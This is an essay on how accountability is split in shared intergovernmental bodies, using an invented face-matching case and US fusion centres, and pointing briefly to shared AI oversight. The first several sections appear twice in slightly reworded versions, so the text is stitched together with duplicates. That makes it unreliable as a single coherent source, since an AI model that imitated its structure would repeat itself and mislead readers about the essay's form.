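# Layered intergovernmental consortia as a model or warning for shared AI oversight bodies

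## How responsibility is divided when governments share a body

A layered consortium is a body whose members sit at different levels (a city, a state, a national government, an international organisation, sometimes a private company) and share its infrastructure or its powers. Police forces form one when they search one another's records through a common database, as do states when they send inspectors abroad through a common agency. The term is not standard. Political scientists mostly write about "collaborative governance". Papadopoulos's *Advancing the Understanding of Accountability Processes in Collaborative Governance* follows earlier authors in defining this as public decision-making that crosses the boundaries between agencies, levels of government, or the public and private sectors, for a purpose that nobody could achieve otherwise. That definition covers much more than shared bodies,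 but its last part explains why governments put up with joint ownership.

The most obvious reason for governments to share a body is cost. Much of the expense of a laboratory or a round-the-clock intelligence desk is the same whether it serves one town or five, so five towns split the bill. Another reason is that a police force's powers usually end at its border, but a stolen car can be driven across it. Sharing a body also lets towns combine their data. Each town holds only its own files, and someone would need to see the files from all three towns to spot a pattern in three burglaries.

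### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Suppose that three cities, Alder, Birch and Cedar, pool their police photographs in one face-matching system. A board with one police chief from each city sets the score at which the software reports a match. Cedar's technicians run the servers. A detective in Alder submits a blurred still from a shop robbery, and the software returns a fifteen-year-old photograph, supplied by Birch, of an innocent man. The detective arrests him without checking where he was during the robbery, and he spends two nights in a cell. Cedar's technicians had known for months that the software did badly with old photographs, but had told nobody.

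A party is responsible if it had the task of acting or preventing a harm, whether or not anyone can enforce that responsibility. Four parties in this story were responsible. The detective should have checked the alibi, Cedar's technicians should have passed on what they knew, Birch should have removed its old photographs, and the board should have set a stricter score.

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This arrangement provides less accountability. The detective answers to Alder's police chief, whom Alder's council can summon, but the council cannot summon a technician who works for Cedar. The board reports to three councils, and none of them can overrule it alone.

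Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. The man will probably sue Alder, whose officer arrested him. If Alder settles, he gets his money, but Cedar's technicians may never have to explain anything. There can also be a full public explanation without any payment. Some legal systems make his claim easier through joint and several liability, which lets an injured person claim the full sum from any liable party and leaves the parties to divide the cost among themselves. He then doesn't have to work out who did what. This doesn't fix the software, but a city that has paid for its neighbours' mistakes has a reason to look into them.

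### Actors and forums

The definition of accountability above shortens one by the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, whose *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or a whole organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a minister, a court, an audit office or even a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, after which the actor may face consequences.

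Bovens holds that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, though not their use, because an actor that risks nothing is only volunteering information. He says "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still often secure redress. An ombudsman or audit office typically exposes the problem, parliament then presses the minister, and the minister presses the head of the agency. In a shared body, that chain may run through several governments, and the least interested one limits how well it works.

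Transparency alone does not meet the definition of accountability. If the three cities had posted the software's error rates on a website, nobody in particular would have had to read them or act on them. Consultation does not meet the definition either, because it happens before a decision and accountability comes after.

Most public organisations answer to several forums at once, such as politicians, courts, auditors, professional peers and interest groups. Each applies its own criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A forum can have the opposite problem when too many actors are behind a bad result.

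### The problem of many hands

Many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, which makes it difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The usual responses are to blame whoever sits at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the whole group, but Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed judging officials personally, by whether their conduct helped to cause the outcome and whether they could have acted otherwise.

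Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, considers the excuse that if one official had not done something, someone else would have. This is often true in a large organisation, but if it excuses one person, it also excuses every possible replacement, and no one is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Under this test, the Alder detective cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that any colleague would have made the same arrest. Ignorance is little better as an excuse, because senior officials can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

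Thompson concedes that after an oil spill or a banking crisis, the sum of every individual fault can still fall well short of the damage. Besides assigning blame for past failures, he proposes appointing particular people to monitor how the organisation is structured and to change it or recommend changes, so that responsibility for the next failure is clear. Such overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the people who know an industry best tend to come from it. The remedy for the problem of many hands may therefore be to add more people, with precisely defined duties. After the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, for instance, the US government split its offshore drilling regulator into three parts because the old agency had been both promoting and policing drilling.

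Thompson criticizes inquiries that leave out individual responsibility. The 9/11 Commission, for example, chose not to assign personal blame. It reported that agencies had failed to share information but did not make clear who should have shared it. A reader who wanted to redesign the offices involved would not know where to start. Thompson's view is that investigators need to know who made which decision, even if they don't publish the names.

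"Many hands" also covers two situations that need different remedies. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which people's acts combine into an outcome for which none of them is responsible, from fragmented responsibility, in which several people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The wrongful arrest is a case of fragmentation. It would come closer to a void if the photograph had been recent, the tests clean, the score conservative and the alibi unverifiable, and the software had picked out a lookalike. Fragmentation calls for someone with the authority to bring the separate responsibilities together, while a void requires someone to create a new duty.

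Thompson wrote mainly about individuals inside organisations. In a layered consortium, some of the contributors are governments with their own voters, budgets and courts. Bovens lists four usual ways of assigning responsibility, and this complicates them. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, but only if the consortium is a legal person rather than just an agreement among members. It can start with whoever is in charge and work down the chain of command, but a board of equals has no one in command. It can hold any one member answerable for the whole. Bovens finds this hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt when the members are people, but it seems less harsh when they are governments, and joint and several liability works in roughly this way for financial claims. Or it can judge each party by its own contribution, which is the fairest approach but depends on good records.

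The law can also treat members unequally. When Bovens wrote, Britain, France and the Netherlands accepted criminal liability for local public bodies but not for organs of the state, so a city could have been criminally liable for an act when a ministry in the same consortium was not.

### The four questions

Four questions follow from all this, and they apply to every case:

- Who decides? This asks who sets the rules of the shared system and who acts on its output. They are often different people.
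- Who must explain? A duty to publish an annual report does not settle this; there has to be a forum that can ask follow-up questions.
- Who can compel a correction? Enforcement power is the legal ability to order a change, impose a penalty or stop an activity. Many oversight bodies, meaning organisations whose task is to check another's conduct, can only recommend.
- Who pays for harm? The answer may be one member, all of them, the shared body itself, or the person harmed.

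In the case of the three cities, responsibility is split untidily. The board decides on the score, and the detective decides whether to make an arrest. The detective has to explain himself in Alder, while the technicians explain themselves in Cedar, if anyone asks them. Alder pays, and nobody outside the board can order a stricter score.

### More places to hide, or more watchers

That untidiness could come from having three cities or from the way they wrote their agreement. There are two plausible, opposing views about how extra members affect accountability.

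On one view, the more members a shared body has, the more easily each can avoid responsibility. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a survey of research on democratic government, describes policy networks that bargain in private and hold public meetings largely for show, so outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Within the European Union, national agencies also belong to EU-wide networks and develop loyalties to both levels, which dilutes responsibility further. Some of this may be deliberate. The political scientist Robert Keohane, quoted in *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* (Schillemans and Bovens 2011), observed that officials in a democracy can hardly refuse to answer to the public, but can increase the number of people they answer to until none has much power over them.

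The overseers can be at fault too. Papadopoulos points to studies of independent agencies in which parliaments and ministries were less watchful than theory predicted because they lacked time, expertise or interest. The agencies were often more forthcoming than the law required, since a reputation for openness protects them from criticism. Oversight is probably harder with shared bodies, because overseers have more actors to follow and less information about each.

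The opposing view is that a body with more members has more overseers. Scott, in *Accountability in the Regulatory State* (2000), calls the underlying idea redundancy, meaning that overseers overlap and each can catch what another misses. His main example is privately run prisons in Britain, where the director answered to the courts, the National Audit Office, an inspectorate, an ombudsman, prison visitors and an on-site Prison Service controller who could impose penalties for breach of contract. If the controller grew too friendly with the director, one of the others would probably notice. Scott's other example is closer to a layered consortium. When the EU and a member state fund a programme jointly, both sets of auditors take an interest in the same money, and EU decision-makers require joint funding partly for that reason.

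Schillemans and Bovens studied five Dutch agencies, the largest with almost 20,000 staff, that answered to both a ministry and a newer board of commissioners. Using documents and some 90 interviews, they looked for seven harms that, according to the literature, a second overseer might cause, including paralysis, excessive cost, blame games and loss of control. Most turned out to be mild or absent, and ministries valued the boards as an early warning system. There was some blame-shifting, however. One ministry official admitted that a board had been blamed in a letter to parliament for a failure it had not caused.

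This is encouraging for the watchers, but I would be much less confident that it applies to consortia, and its findings don't suggest otherwise.

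## How responsibility is divided when governments share a body

A layered consortium is a body whose members sit at different levels (a city, a state, a national government, an international organisation, sometimes a private company) and share its infrastructure or its powers. Examples include police forces that search one another's records through a common database and states that send inspectors abroad through a common agency. The term is not standard, and political scientists mostly write about "collaborative governance" instead. Papadopoulos's *Advancing the Understanding of Accountability Processes in Collaborative Governance* uses a definition from earlier work, in which the term means public decision-making that crosses the boundaries between agencies, levels of government, or the public and private sectors, for a purpose that nobody could achieve otherwise. This definition covers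 much more than shared bodies, but the shared purpose it describes explains why governments tolerate joint ownership.

The most obvious reason for governments to share a body is cost. Much of the expense of a laboratory or a round-the-clock intelligence desk stays the same whether it serves one town or five, so five towns can split the bill. Another reason is that a police force's powers usually end at its border, while crimes such as car theft can cross it. A shared body can also combine data, which makes it possible to spot a pattern in three burglaries in three towns when each town holds only its own file.

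### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Suppose three cities, Alder, Birch and Cedar, pool their police photographs in one face-matching system. A board with one police chief from each city sets the score at which the software reports a match. Cedar's technicians run the servers. A detective in Alder submits a blurred still from a shop robbery, and the software returns a fifteen-year-old photograph of an innocent man from Birch's files. The detective arrests him without checking where he was on the day of the robbery, and he spends two nights in a cell. Cedar's technicians had known for months that the software did badly with old photographs but had told nobody.

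A party is responsible if it had the task of acting or of preventing a harm, whether or not anyone can enforce that task. Several parties in this story were responsible. The detective should have checked the alibi, Cedar's technicians should have passed on what they knew, Birch should have removed its old photographs, and the board should have set a stricter score.

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. There is less of it when governments share a body. The detective answers to Alder's police chief, whom Alder's council can summon, but the council cannot summon a technician who works for Cedar. The board reports to three councils, none of which can overrule it alone.

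Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. The man will probably sue Alder, whose officer arrested him. If Alder settles, he gets his money, but Cedar's technicians may never have to explain anything. He could also get a full public explanation and no payment. Some legal systems have joint and several liability, which lets an injured person claim the full sum from any liable party and leaves the parties to divide it among themselves. The man then doesn't have to work out who did what. This doesn't fix the software, but a city that has paid for its neighbours' mistakes at least has a reason to look into them.

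### Actors and forums

The definition of accountability above shortens one that the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens gives in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or a whole organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a minister, a court, an audit office or even a journalist, can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may then face consequences.

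He insists that consequences be possible, though not that they be imposed, because an actor that risks nothing is only volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because it leaves room for ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anybody but can still be good at securing redress. An ombudsman or an audit office exposes the problem, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the head of the agency. In a shared body that chain may run through several governments, and the least interested of them limits how well it works.

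Transparency alone does not meet the definition of accountability. If the three cities had posted the software's error rates on a website, nobody in particular would have had to read them or act on them. Consultation does not meet it either, because it happens before there is a decision to account for.

Most public organisations answer to several forums at once, such as politicians, courts, auditors, professional peers and interest groups. Each applies its own criteria, and Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. A forum can also face the opposite problem, when too many actors contributed to a bad result.

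### The problem of many hands

Many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, which makes it difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for the outcome. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this "the problem of many hands." The usual responses are to blame the person at the top of the hierarchy or the whole group. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility and proposed judging officials personally, by whether their conduct helped to cause the outcome and whether they could have acted otherwise.

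In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) considers the excuse that if one official had not done something, someone else would have. This is often true in a large organisation, but if it excuses one person, it also excuses every possible replacement, leaving no one responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. By this test, the Alder detective is not excused by the fact that any colleague would have made the same arrest. Ignorance is little better as an excuse, since senior officials can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

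Thompson concedes that after an oil spill or a banking crisis, the sum of individual faults can fall well short of the damage. He therefore proposes also assigning responsibility for the future, by appointing particular people to monitor the organisation's structure and to change it or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whose job it was if the structure fails again. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the people who know an industry best tend to come from it. Solving the problem of many hands may therefore require adding more people, with precisely defined duties. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, for instance, the US government split its offshore drilling regulator into three parts because the old agency had been both promoting and policing drilling.

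Thompson criticizes inquiries that do not examine individual responsibility. The commission on the September 11, 2001 attacks chose not to assign personal blame, and reported failures to share information without making clear who should have shared it. A reader who wanted to redesign the offices involved would not know where to start. He thinks an inquiry must find out who made which decision, even if it does not publish their names.

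"Many hands" also covers two situations that call for different repairs. Braham and van Hees define a responsibility void as a case where people's acts combine into an outcome for which none of them is responsible, and fragmented responsibility as a case where several people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The wrongful arrest is a case of fragmentation. It would come closer to a void if the photograph had been recent, the tests clean, the score cautious and the man without an alibi, and the software had picked out a lookalike. Fragmentation calls for someone with the authority to bring the separate responsibilities together, while a void requires somebody to create a new duty because there are no existing responsibilities to combine.

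Thompson's problem of many hands concerns individuals inside organisations. In a layered consortium, some of the hands are governments with their own voters, budgets and courts, which disrupts the four usual ways of dealing with the problem that Bovens lists. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, which works if the consortium is a legal person but not if it is only an agreement among members. It can question those at the top first and then work down the chain of command, but a board of equals has no one at the top. It can hold any one member answerable for the whole. Bovens finds this hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt when the members are people, but it seems less harsh when they are governments, and joint and several liability works in roughly this way for financial claims. Finally, it can judge each party by its own contribution, which Bovens considers the morally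 soundest approach and which depends on good records.

The law can also treat members of a consortium unequally. When Bovens wrote, Britain, France and the Netherlands accepted criminal liability for local public bodies but not for organs of the state, so a city could have been criminally liable for an act while a ministry in the same consortium was not.

### The four questions

Four questions follow from all this, and they apply to every case:

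- Who decides? One party may set the rules of the shared system while another acts on its output.
- Who must explain? A duty to publish an annual report does not settle this; there has to be a forum that can ask follow-up questions.
- Who can compel a correction? Enforcement power is the legal ability to order a change, impose a penalty or stop an activity. Some oversight bodies, meaning organisations whose task is to check another's conduct, can only recommend.
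- Who pays for harm? It may be one member, all of them, the shared body itself, or the person who suffered it.

In the three cities, these responsibilities fall to different parties. The board decides on the score, and the detective decides on the arrest. The detective explains himself in Alder, and the technicians explain themselves in Cedar if anyone asks. Nobody outside the board can order a stricter score, and Alder covers the costs.

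### More places to hide, or more watchers

That untidiness may come from having three cities or from the way they wrote their agreement. Adding members to a shared body could plausibly either strengthen or weaken accountability.

On one view, adding members to a shared body makes it easier for each of them to avoid responsibility. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a survey of research on democratic government, describes policy networks in which the real bargaining happens in private and the public meetings are largely for show, so outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Some of this obscurity may be deliberate. The political scientist Robert Keohane, quoted in *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* (Schillemans and Bovens, 2011), observed that an official in a democracy can hardly dismiss the public's claims outright, but can increase the number of people he answers to until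 none of them has much power over him.

The overseers can be at fault too. Papadopoulos cites studies in which parliaments and ministries monitored independent agencies less closely than theory predicted, because they lacked time, expertise or interest. The agencies often disclosed more than the law required, since a good reputation protects them from criticism. Shared bodies are probably harder to oversee, because there are more actors to follow and less information about each.

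The opposing view is that more members provide more oversight, since each can check the rest. Scott, in *Accountability in the Regulatory State* (2000), calls the underlying idea redundancy, meaning that overseers overlap and each can catch what another misses. His main example is the privately run prison in Britain, whose director answered to the courts, the National Audit Office, an inspectorate, an ombudsman, prison visitors and an on-site Prison Service controller who could impose penalties for breach of contract. If the controller grew too friendly with the director, one of the others would probably notice. Another of his examples is closer to a layered consortium. When the EU and a member state fund a programme jointly, both sets of auditors take an interest in the same money, and he thinks the EU intends this.

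Schillemans and Bovens studied five Dutch agencies, the largest with almost 20,000 staff, that answered to both a ministry and a newer board of commissioners. Using documents and about 90 interviews, they looked for seven harms that the literature suggested a second overseer might cause, including paralysis, excessive cost, blame games and loss of control. Most were mild or absent, and ministries valued the boards as an early warning system. There was some blame-shifting: one ministry official admitted that a board had been blamed in a letter to parliament for a failure it did not cause.

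The same study offers a reason for the mild results. In every conflict the researchers found between a board and a ministry, the ministry won. The second overseer did little harm because everyone knew the ministry had the last word. A consortium of equal governments often has nobody in that position, which limits how far the results apply to it.

Redundancy can also fail. Scott warns that if an actor hides the same information from several overseers, they may all fail together. Sagan's article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, about security at American nuclear sites after 2001, argues that adding guards can increase the risks it is meant to reduce. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Auditors do different work from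 guards, but one can imagine redundancy backfiring among them too if each assumes that another has looked.

Much seems to depend on what a member does when it notices another's failure. A city that expects to share the bill may speak up early, or it may keep quiet if a scandal would taint all three. The number of members does not determine which it will do, and research on blame also suggests that design matters. *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation* (2021) found that governments attract a smaller share of public blame when they delegate to a body outside their control, and that there is less blame overall when the body sits outside the government apparatus. *No place to hide*, by Zangl, Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues, argues that responsibility is sometimes clear even in an organisation as complex as the EU, so member states cannot count on hiding behind it. Public blame is less precise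 than accountability, however, and can fall on the wrong party.

### Why AI raises the question, and how the cases were chosen

Governments and AI companies are now proposing to pool inspection, computing power and incident reports, for reasons much like those behind older consortia. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the European Union's AI Act, finds a many-hands problem in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Different parties develop, deploy and operate them, and none has a complete view of the risks. The firms that maintain the tools these agents rely on often fall outside the Act's main categories. The paper argues that an adequate response needs information about the whole ecosystem that no single actor can obtain. If that is right, someone has to pool this information, and responsibility for the pool has to be assigned.

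The older cases range from local to global: American fusion centres, where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence; networks of licence plate readers; the safety overseers of the Washington Metro; the EU's police agency Europol and its border agency Frontex; the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates; and EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers for Europe. The last case is oversight shared between companies, from nuclear operators to AI laboratories. The main reason to compare the cases is that they differ in who owns what is shared, who can enforce rules and who pays. The Washington Metro is especially useful because the same three governments replaced a failed overseer with a new one. New rules helped, which suggests that layered membership alone was not the problem.

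The selection of cases leans towards failure. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* notes that investigative journalists look for blunders and seldom take an interest in policies that work. Official inquiries also tend to follow disasters. A shared laboratory that has run without trouble for thirty years therefore leaves little evidence to study. The cases can show how accountability broke down in particular consortia and whether the fixes lasted, but not how often layered consortia go wrong.

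## US fusion centres: local ownership, federal support and disputed oversight

State police in the US had run intelligence units for decades, but the attacks of September 11, 2001 gave states a reason to build fusion centres, which brought in federal agencies, and sometimes companies, alongside state and local police. The national commission on the attacks concluded that the plot had gone undetected because foreign intelligence agencies watched for threats abroad, while domestic agencies waited for evidence of a threat inside the country. Local police also seemed well placed to notice signs of a plot. Officials promoting the centres cited a man in Torrance, California, who dropped his mobile phone during a string of petrol station robberies. Police searched the phone and uncovered a group planning attacks.

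By January 2008 there were more than 40 centres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Centers*, and there are now about 80. Many grew out of the old state police units. They follow no single model, and no single statute created the network or defined its mission. Many centres first focused on terrorism, then expanded to all crimes and later to "all hazards", which includes natural disasters. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, is one of their main critics. Its *DHS at 20* (2022) describes the expansion partly as a way to recruit members, since agencies that did not feel threatened by terrorists had little reason to join.

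### Who owns, staffs and pays for a centre

A state's governor designates its fusion centres, and the federal government accepts the choice. State and local governments own and run them. Most of the staff are state and local police, who work beside emergency managers, public health officials, National Guard members, selected companies, and officers from the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The department also supplies training, security clearances and connections to federal databases.

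The network cost about $322 million to run in 2016, according to figures in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Advancing the Homeland Security Information Sharing Environment* (2017). States paid roughly 35 percent and local governments 25 percent. Homeland Security grants covered another 19 percent, and direct federal spending, such as federal staff salaries, covered 16 percent.

The department sends the grants to an agency in each state, which decides how much to pass on to the fusion centre. Federal guidance required states to spend something on their centres but set no minimum, so a state could in theory comply by handing over one dollar, as the committee's staff pointed out. In 34 of the 56 states and territories, the grant agency is part of the emergency management department, while almost every fusion centre belongs to a police body. The staff found that relations between grant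 agencies and fusion centres often depended on personalities.

As a result, the department can attach conditions to its money but cannot decide how much of it each centre gets. In 2017, its inspector general reported that the department still could not accurately track what it spent on fusion centres. The main state grant had fallen by 52 percent since 2008 and the urban grant by 30 percent, and three federal inspectors general warned that the department could lose its influence over the network as funding declined.

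### How a report travels

Suppose a shopper in a small town sees a man photographing a bridge and rings the police. Training materials from the Department of Homeland Security listed taking photographs, asking questions and using binoculars as behaviours worth reporting. An officer writes a suspicious activity report and sends it to the fusion centre, where an analyst decides whether it could point to terrorism. If so, the analyst uploads it to a national system such as the FBI's eGuardian.

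Police and the public submitted about 100,000 of these reports between 2010 and 2017. The department claimed that around a third had some link to terrorism, but the Brennan Center for Justice notes that only 2.3 percent furthered an FBI investigation or involved someone on the terrorist watch list. This low figure is not damning in itself, because a tip line has to accept many useless tips to catch a good one. But when so few reports are useful, the outcome for the man on the bridge depends heavily on the analyst.

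Fusion centres also pass information down to local police. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security warned that someone was leaving piles of bricks around the country for rioters to use. Maine's fusion centre sent the alerts on to police departments. The original source was a far-right social media account that spread conspiracy theories. Minnesota's centre removed an FBI analyst's doubts from a report about a possible car bomb and presented the threat as definite, but no such attack took place.

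Each office in a chain like this can assume that another has checked the facts. One fusion centre leader admitted that if staff had to verify everything independently, they "would be sharing almost no information". Copying makes the problem worse, because a detective who finds four copies of the same information could easily take them for separate sources. An FBI bulletin, for example, may go out on one network, reappear on a second, and then appear on a third in a fusion centre's report and on a fourth in an investigator's file.

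Requests for information can also be made less formally, by email, by phone or in conversation with a colleague. A coalition of advocacy groups gives two examples in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1095 (Pérez)* (2026), an analysis of a bill to regulate California's centres. San Francisco had banned its own use of facial recognition, and local police got around the ban by asking a fusion centre for help. In Orange County, federal immigration agents asked a police officer at the local centre to run searches on people. Both accounts come from groups that support the bill, but they show how a shared office lets someone use a colleague's powers.

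### Different superiors and different rules

People who work side by side in a fusion centre can have different bosses. California's main centre, the State Threat Assessment Center, is run jointly by the state's Highway Patrol, Office of Emergency Services and Department of Justice. A Highway Patrol officer there answers to the Highway Patrol, while a federal intelligence officer answers to the Department of Homeland Security, which has regional directors to monitor its field staff. Neither boss can question both officers about a bad report they produced together.

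They may also work under different rules. Since 1980 a federal regulation has barred police from keeping intelligence about people in certain federally funded shared systems unless they reasonably suspect those people of a crime. The regulation also excludes information on politics and religion unless it directly relates to criminal conduct, and it requires agencies to purge records after five years. The Homeland Security Information Network, by contrast, places almost no limits on the kinds of information users can share.

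According to the Brennan Center, federal officials tried after 2001 to get around the 1980 regulation so that fusion centres could collect tips that fell below its threshold. The Justice Department proposed amending the regulation in 2008, but the proposal failed after civil rights groups and even associations of police intelligence officials objected. Meanwhile, federal agencies were building new systems for suspicious activity reports with a lower threshold. Several police agencies and fusion centre leaders resisted using them because the threshold violated the regulation or their own policies. The official running one system then raised its threshold to win them over, but Justice Department officials quietly told police to read the new wording loosely enough to match the FBI's weaker standard.

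This is a hostile account by an advocacy group, but it complicates the idea that local agencies are the least reliable members. Some of them held out for the stricter rule, but it did little good because the same tip could enter the network through another channel with a lower threshold.

The federal government can also apply pressure when a state tightens its rules. The California Values Act of 2017 limits what local police may share with immigration agents. That year, the House Homeland Security Committee's staff warned that state laws restricting cooperation with federal agencies could undermine progress made since 2001. They recommended that the Department of Homeland Security track the effect of a new Californian law and use the results to judge whether it was worth posting its officers to centres there. A Californian police officer who refuses to help with a deportation may therefore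 be obeying state law but displeasing the federal government, which supplies some of the centre's staff and money.

### The Senate investigation and the House reviews

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the first comprehensive congressional study of the centres in October 2012, after two years of work. Its staff read more than 80,000 pages of intelligence reports, emails and audits, surveyed centres across the country and interviewed dozens of officials. They concentrated on 13 months of reports from 2009 and 2010 that Homeland Security officers stationed at the centres had drafted for wider circulation.

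The department cancelled 188 of 610 drafts, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken its rules on civil liberties and privacy. The subcommittee called the reporting as a whole "oftentimes shoddy, rarely timely". Most of it had nothing to do with terrorism, and some repeated material that was already public. One report dealt with a Muslim community group's list of recommended books. The staff found no clear example of a fusion centre providing intelligence that had helped disrupt a terrorist plot.

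The cancellations show that one safeguard worked, since headquarters staff read the drafts and stopped nearly a third of them. They also show that the fault lay with the single federal department that employed the officers writing the reports and had not trained them properly for the task. Layered membership may have supplied the officers with poor material, but it does not explain their lack of training.

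Layering helps to explain the uncertainty about how much the federal government spent on the centres. Estimates ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*. States were supposed to audit the grants, but did so inconsistently and often failed to separate fusion centre spending from other programmes. Senator Tom Coburn, the Oklahoma Republican who launched the Senate investigation, told Johnson (2012) of NPR that the cost was "probably in excess of" $1.4 billion.

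The subcommittee found that senior officials in the department had known about the problems but had not always told Congress or fixed them promptly. Coburn said the department initially resisted the subcommittee's requests for documents, saying that they were privileged, too sensitive or covered by confidentiality agreements, or that they did not exist. A town council seeking information would probably meet at least as much resistance as the Senate did.

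The department called the report outdated and inaccurate, and said it ignored the benefits to local governments of working with federal intelligence officials. Dansky (2012), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, noted that the subcommittee's parent committee denounced the report soon after its release and credited the centres with a significant role in many recent terrorism cases. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Information Sharing and State and Local Fusion Centers* had already described the centres as the primary point for sharing terrorist threat information between levels of government.

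The House committee's majority staff reviewed the network in 2013 and again in 2017. In the first review, they complained that the lack of a national strategy was holding the centres back. For the second, they visited ten centres, met people from five more and surveyed 78, of which 68 replied. They also met federal agencies and drew on hearings. They reported significant progress since 2013, with more cooperation between centres and better links to fire and ambulance services. Most of their complaints were that the centres needed more support, such as additional intelligence officers, security clearances and access to federal databases.

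The two chambers applied partly different tests. The Senate subcommittee asked whether the centres had helped federal agencies fight terrorism, while the House staff asked whether the network was maturing and whether information flowed in both directions. A centre could fail the Senate's test and still pass the House's, especially if it mostly helped local police with burglaries and drugs.

The Senate's evidence is stronger on its narrower question because its staff read the centres' intelligence reports directly. However, that evidence is old, and the reports covered little more than a year. The House relied heavily on the people who ran or supported the centres, who had good reasons to describe them favourably. The department's annual assessments have a similar weakness because they rely on what centres report about themselves, and the department lists communicating the centres' value as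 the assessments' first goal.

In the centres' favour, they reportedly warned federal agencies about social media posts in which far-right militants prepared for violence at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. FBI and Homeland Security leaders ignored these and similar warnings. The Brennan Center suggests that those leaders may have grown used to discounting poor reports from the centres, though it also mentions bias as a possible reason. Even when a centre is right, it may have no power over the agency that needs to act.

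### BlueLeaks and the shared contractor

In 2020 politically motivated hackers exploited a security flaw at a fusion centre contractor and took 269 gigabytes of data. The data came from 251 law enforcement agencies as well as the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Guard, and went back to 1996. The leak, known as BlueLeaks, included personal information on about 700,000 law enforcement officers, and on witnesses, victims and suspects.

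A private contractor adds another party to the problem of many hands. A woman who witnessed a robbery, for example, might later find her name in the leak. She gave it to her local police, who shared it with a fusion centre, which relied on a contractor she had never heard of. The police can say they did not run the contractor's servers. The centre can say it hired a specialist to do so, and the contractor may have a duty to its customers but none to her. The federal government is little help, because it does not vet the private firms that fusion centres hire.

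Pooling data made the security flaw more damaging, because one break-in exposed the files of hundreds of agencies. A small police department may also have had no say in choosing the firm that lost its data. But layering did not create the flaw, since any police force can hire a careless contractor.

Almost six years after BlueLeaks, basic facts about its aftermath were still hard to find. In February 2026 Sabrina Cervantes, a California state senator, described BlueLeaks in her *Request for an Audit of Fusion Centers in California* (2026). She asked how many people had lost personal information in breaches at the state's six centres, and how they "were notified and compensated".

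Much of what outsiders know about the centres' monitoring of protests also comes from the stolen documents. The Brennan Center for Justice says that the public learns about abuses almost entirely through leaks, journalism and records requests, because official overseers produce so little. No government had carried out a public inquiry, so the public learned much about the monitoring through a hack that harmed some of the people whose details it exposed.

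### California's audit and its bill

California tried two remedies in 2026, an audit and a bill. Cervantes's letter asked the legislature's audit committee to have the State Auditor investigate the centres. She wrote that they had operated in secrecy for three decades, but that figure is too high, since she dated the first centre to after the 2001 attacks in the same letter. Her complaint about oversight is better supported. She reported that legislative offices had repeatedly sought information through formal inquiries and public records requests, without success.

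Many of the questions in the letter, which run to several pages, are about particular people. For each person with access to a centre, Cervantes wanted to know who selects, trains and supervises them, who reviews their performance and who investigates possible violations. She asked similar questions about National Guard members, federal officers and private contractors, and requested anonymised descriptions of disciplinary measures. She also asked how a centre withdraws false information after sending it to others. Her questions are close to what Dennis Thompson wanted from public inquiries, because they are meant to identify the person responsible.

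Much of the letter's background follows the Brennan Center's report, in places almost word for word, and that report draws on the 2012 Senate investigation. Criticisms that appear in all three are therefore not three independent findings. An audit could be useful partly because the auditor can check these criticisms directly against the records.

The Joint Legislative Audit Committee approved the audit request on March 24. The California State Auditor's *California Fusion Centers* sets out the scope of audit 2026-134, which covers the State Threat Assessment Center and two local centres. The auditor is to examine who may take part in the centres and under whose supervision, whether the law authorises the centres to collect and share information as they do, how they correct misleading information, and what share of their money comes from each source.

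The audit's scope is narrower than the request. It includes data breaches and whether the centres responded appropriately, but it does not mention training, disciplinary measures or compensation for victims. The auditor may also look into other significant issues. The phrase "to the extent possible" appears repeatedly, including in the instructions to identify federal and private staff and to evaluate data sharing with the federal government. A state auditor can open a state agency's files but may have to rely on the FBI's cooperation to see the FBI's files.

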